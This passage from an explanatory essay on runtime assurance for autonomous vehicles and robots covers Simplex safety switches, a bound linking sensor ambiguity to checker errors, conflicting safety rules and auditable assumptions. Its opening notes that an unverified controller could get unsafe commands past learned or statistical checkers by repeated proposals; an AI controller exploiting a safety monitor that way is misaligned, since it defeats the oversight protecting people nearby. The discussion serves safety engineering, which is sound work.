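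An unverified controller can't get an unsafe command past a classic Simplex switch by making repeated proposals, because the switch applies a fixed rule to an exactly known state. Repeated proposals are a risk in newer designs that evaluate them with a learned critic, random simulations or a statistical test.

### Two states that look alike

No checker can make up for sensors that can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one. Suppose holding speed is safe on a dry road but not on black ice. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the checker permits an unsafe command on ice, and $\beta$ the probability that it fails to permit holding speed on the dry road. Let $\delta$ measure how well the available data distinguish the two roads, from 0 if the data are equally likely on both to 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

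$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

The checker's decision depends only on the data, so the probability that it permits the command differs between the two roads by at most $\delta$. It permits the command on ice with probability at most $\alpha$, so it permits the command on the dry road with probability at most $\alpha + \delta$.

The checker may permit a command at most 1% of the time when it is dangerous. If the camera can't distinguish the roads at all, the checker must also refuse that command at least 99% of the time on a dry road, where it is harmless. With $\delta = 0.3$, it can permit the command at most 31% of the time on a dry road. Permitting it there 95% of the time requires $\delta$ of at least 0.94.

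A machine with poor sensors can still be safe. Engineers can forbid driving in freezing weather, which rules out the ice in advance. The checker can permit only commands that are safe on both roads, or hand over to the backup if there are none. Better sensors can raise $\delta$, but collecting more data doesn't help if the data are identical on both roads.

The theorems do not provide a way to find the safe commands or prove that the backup works. They also cover only one checker. Wan and colleagues say the risk calculation would have to be redone for several checkers on separate actuators.

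### What runtime assurance never promised

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish safety, which is freedom from harm, from reliability, which is consistent performance, and runtime assurance addresses only safety. A car that stops and never moves again satisfies a rule against collisions, but it doesn't finish its trip. Finishing the task needs its own check, such as the mission monitor that Tsai and Hariri built for driving.

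The guarantee also excludes harms that the safety rule doesn't cover. A warehouse robot can keep a safe distance from everyone and still carry a chemical into a room where that chemical is forbidden. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a safety filter doesn't determine whether the site's policy permits an action. A broader rule would help only if engineers could express it in quantities that the filter can evaluate.

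Rules can conflict even if the system can satisfy each one separately. Suppose a car moving at 20 meters per second is 50 meters from a wall, with a truck close behind. Stopping before the wall requires braking at 4 meters per second squared or more, but the truck will hit the car if it brakes at more than 3. No backup controller can prevent both collisions, although either one could be prevented separately. Engineers therefore can't find the recoverable region for both rules by taking the overlap of the two separate regions.

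Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle such conflicts in aircraft. One design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, has a separate monitor and recovery for each danger and deals with the most critical first, so it might steer an aircraft into a forbidden area to avoid the ground. The other, an integrated system, can look for a maneuver that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

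Other people and machines may behave in ways the model excludes. In the following-distance example, a car that can brake at 0.6 g needs a gap of 26.9 meters if the car ahead brakes at no more than 0.7 g. If the car ahead has better tires and brakes at 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 meters, so the follower is 13.6 meters too close. A car sliding backward down an icy hill breaks another assumption. Engineers can assume worse behavior, but then the car must always keep a larger gap.

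### Is a narrow guarantee still worth having?

The guarantee depends on many conditions, so critics could say that it guarantees very little. Its defenders reply that engineers can write the conditions down and check them one by one. Nobody can check a neural network with millions of parameters this way, but an auditor can ask the manufacturer for evidence, such as a track test, that the brakes achieve 5 meters per second squared.

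Zheng and colleagues propose recording the conditions as contracts between components. A perception system's contract might list the weather, sensor quality and delays under which its results hold. If those conditions fail, the system should report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful answer. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) suggests checking the premises during operation, including whether the measurements are fresh, whether the model still applies and whether the backup can still work.

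Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each, so that the car doesn't have to allow for ice in summer. The car selects a region from evidence such as maps and temperature. The proof holds within each region, but it remains uncertain whether the car has selected the right one.

This reply is strong because it replaces a vague worry about the whole system with specific questions that tests can help answer. But an audit can miss a condition that nobody thought to write down, as happened with the following-distance formula. Checks during operation are also limited, because a car whose sensors can't distinguish black ice from dry asphalt can't determine which region it is in. Koopman and colleagues would have the car switch to the icy region before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather,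 even if it hasn't detected ice.
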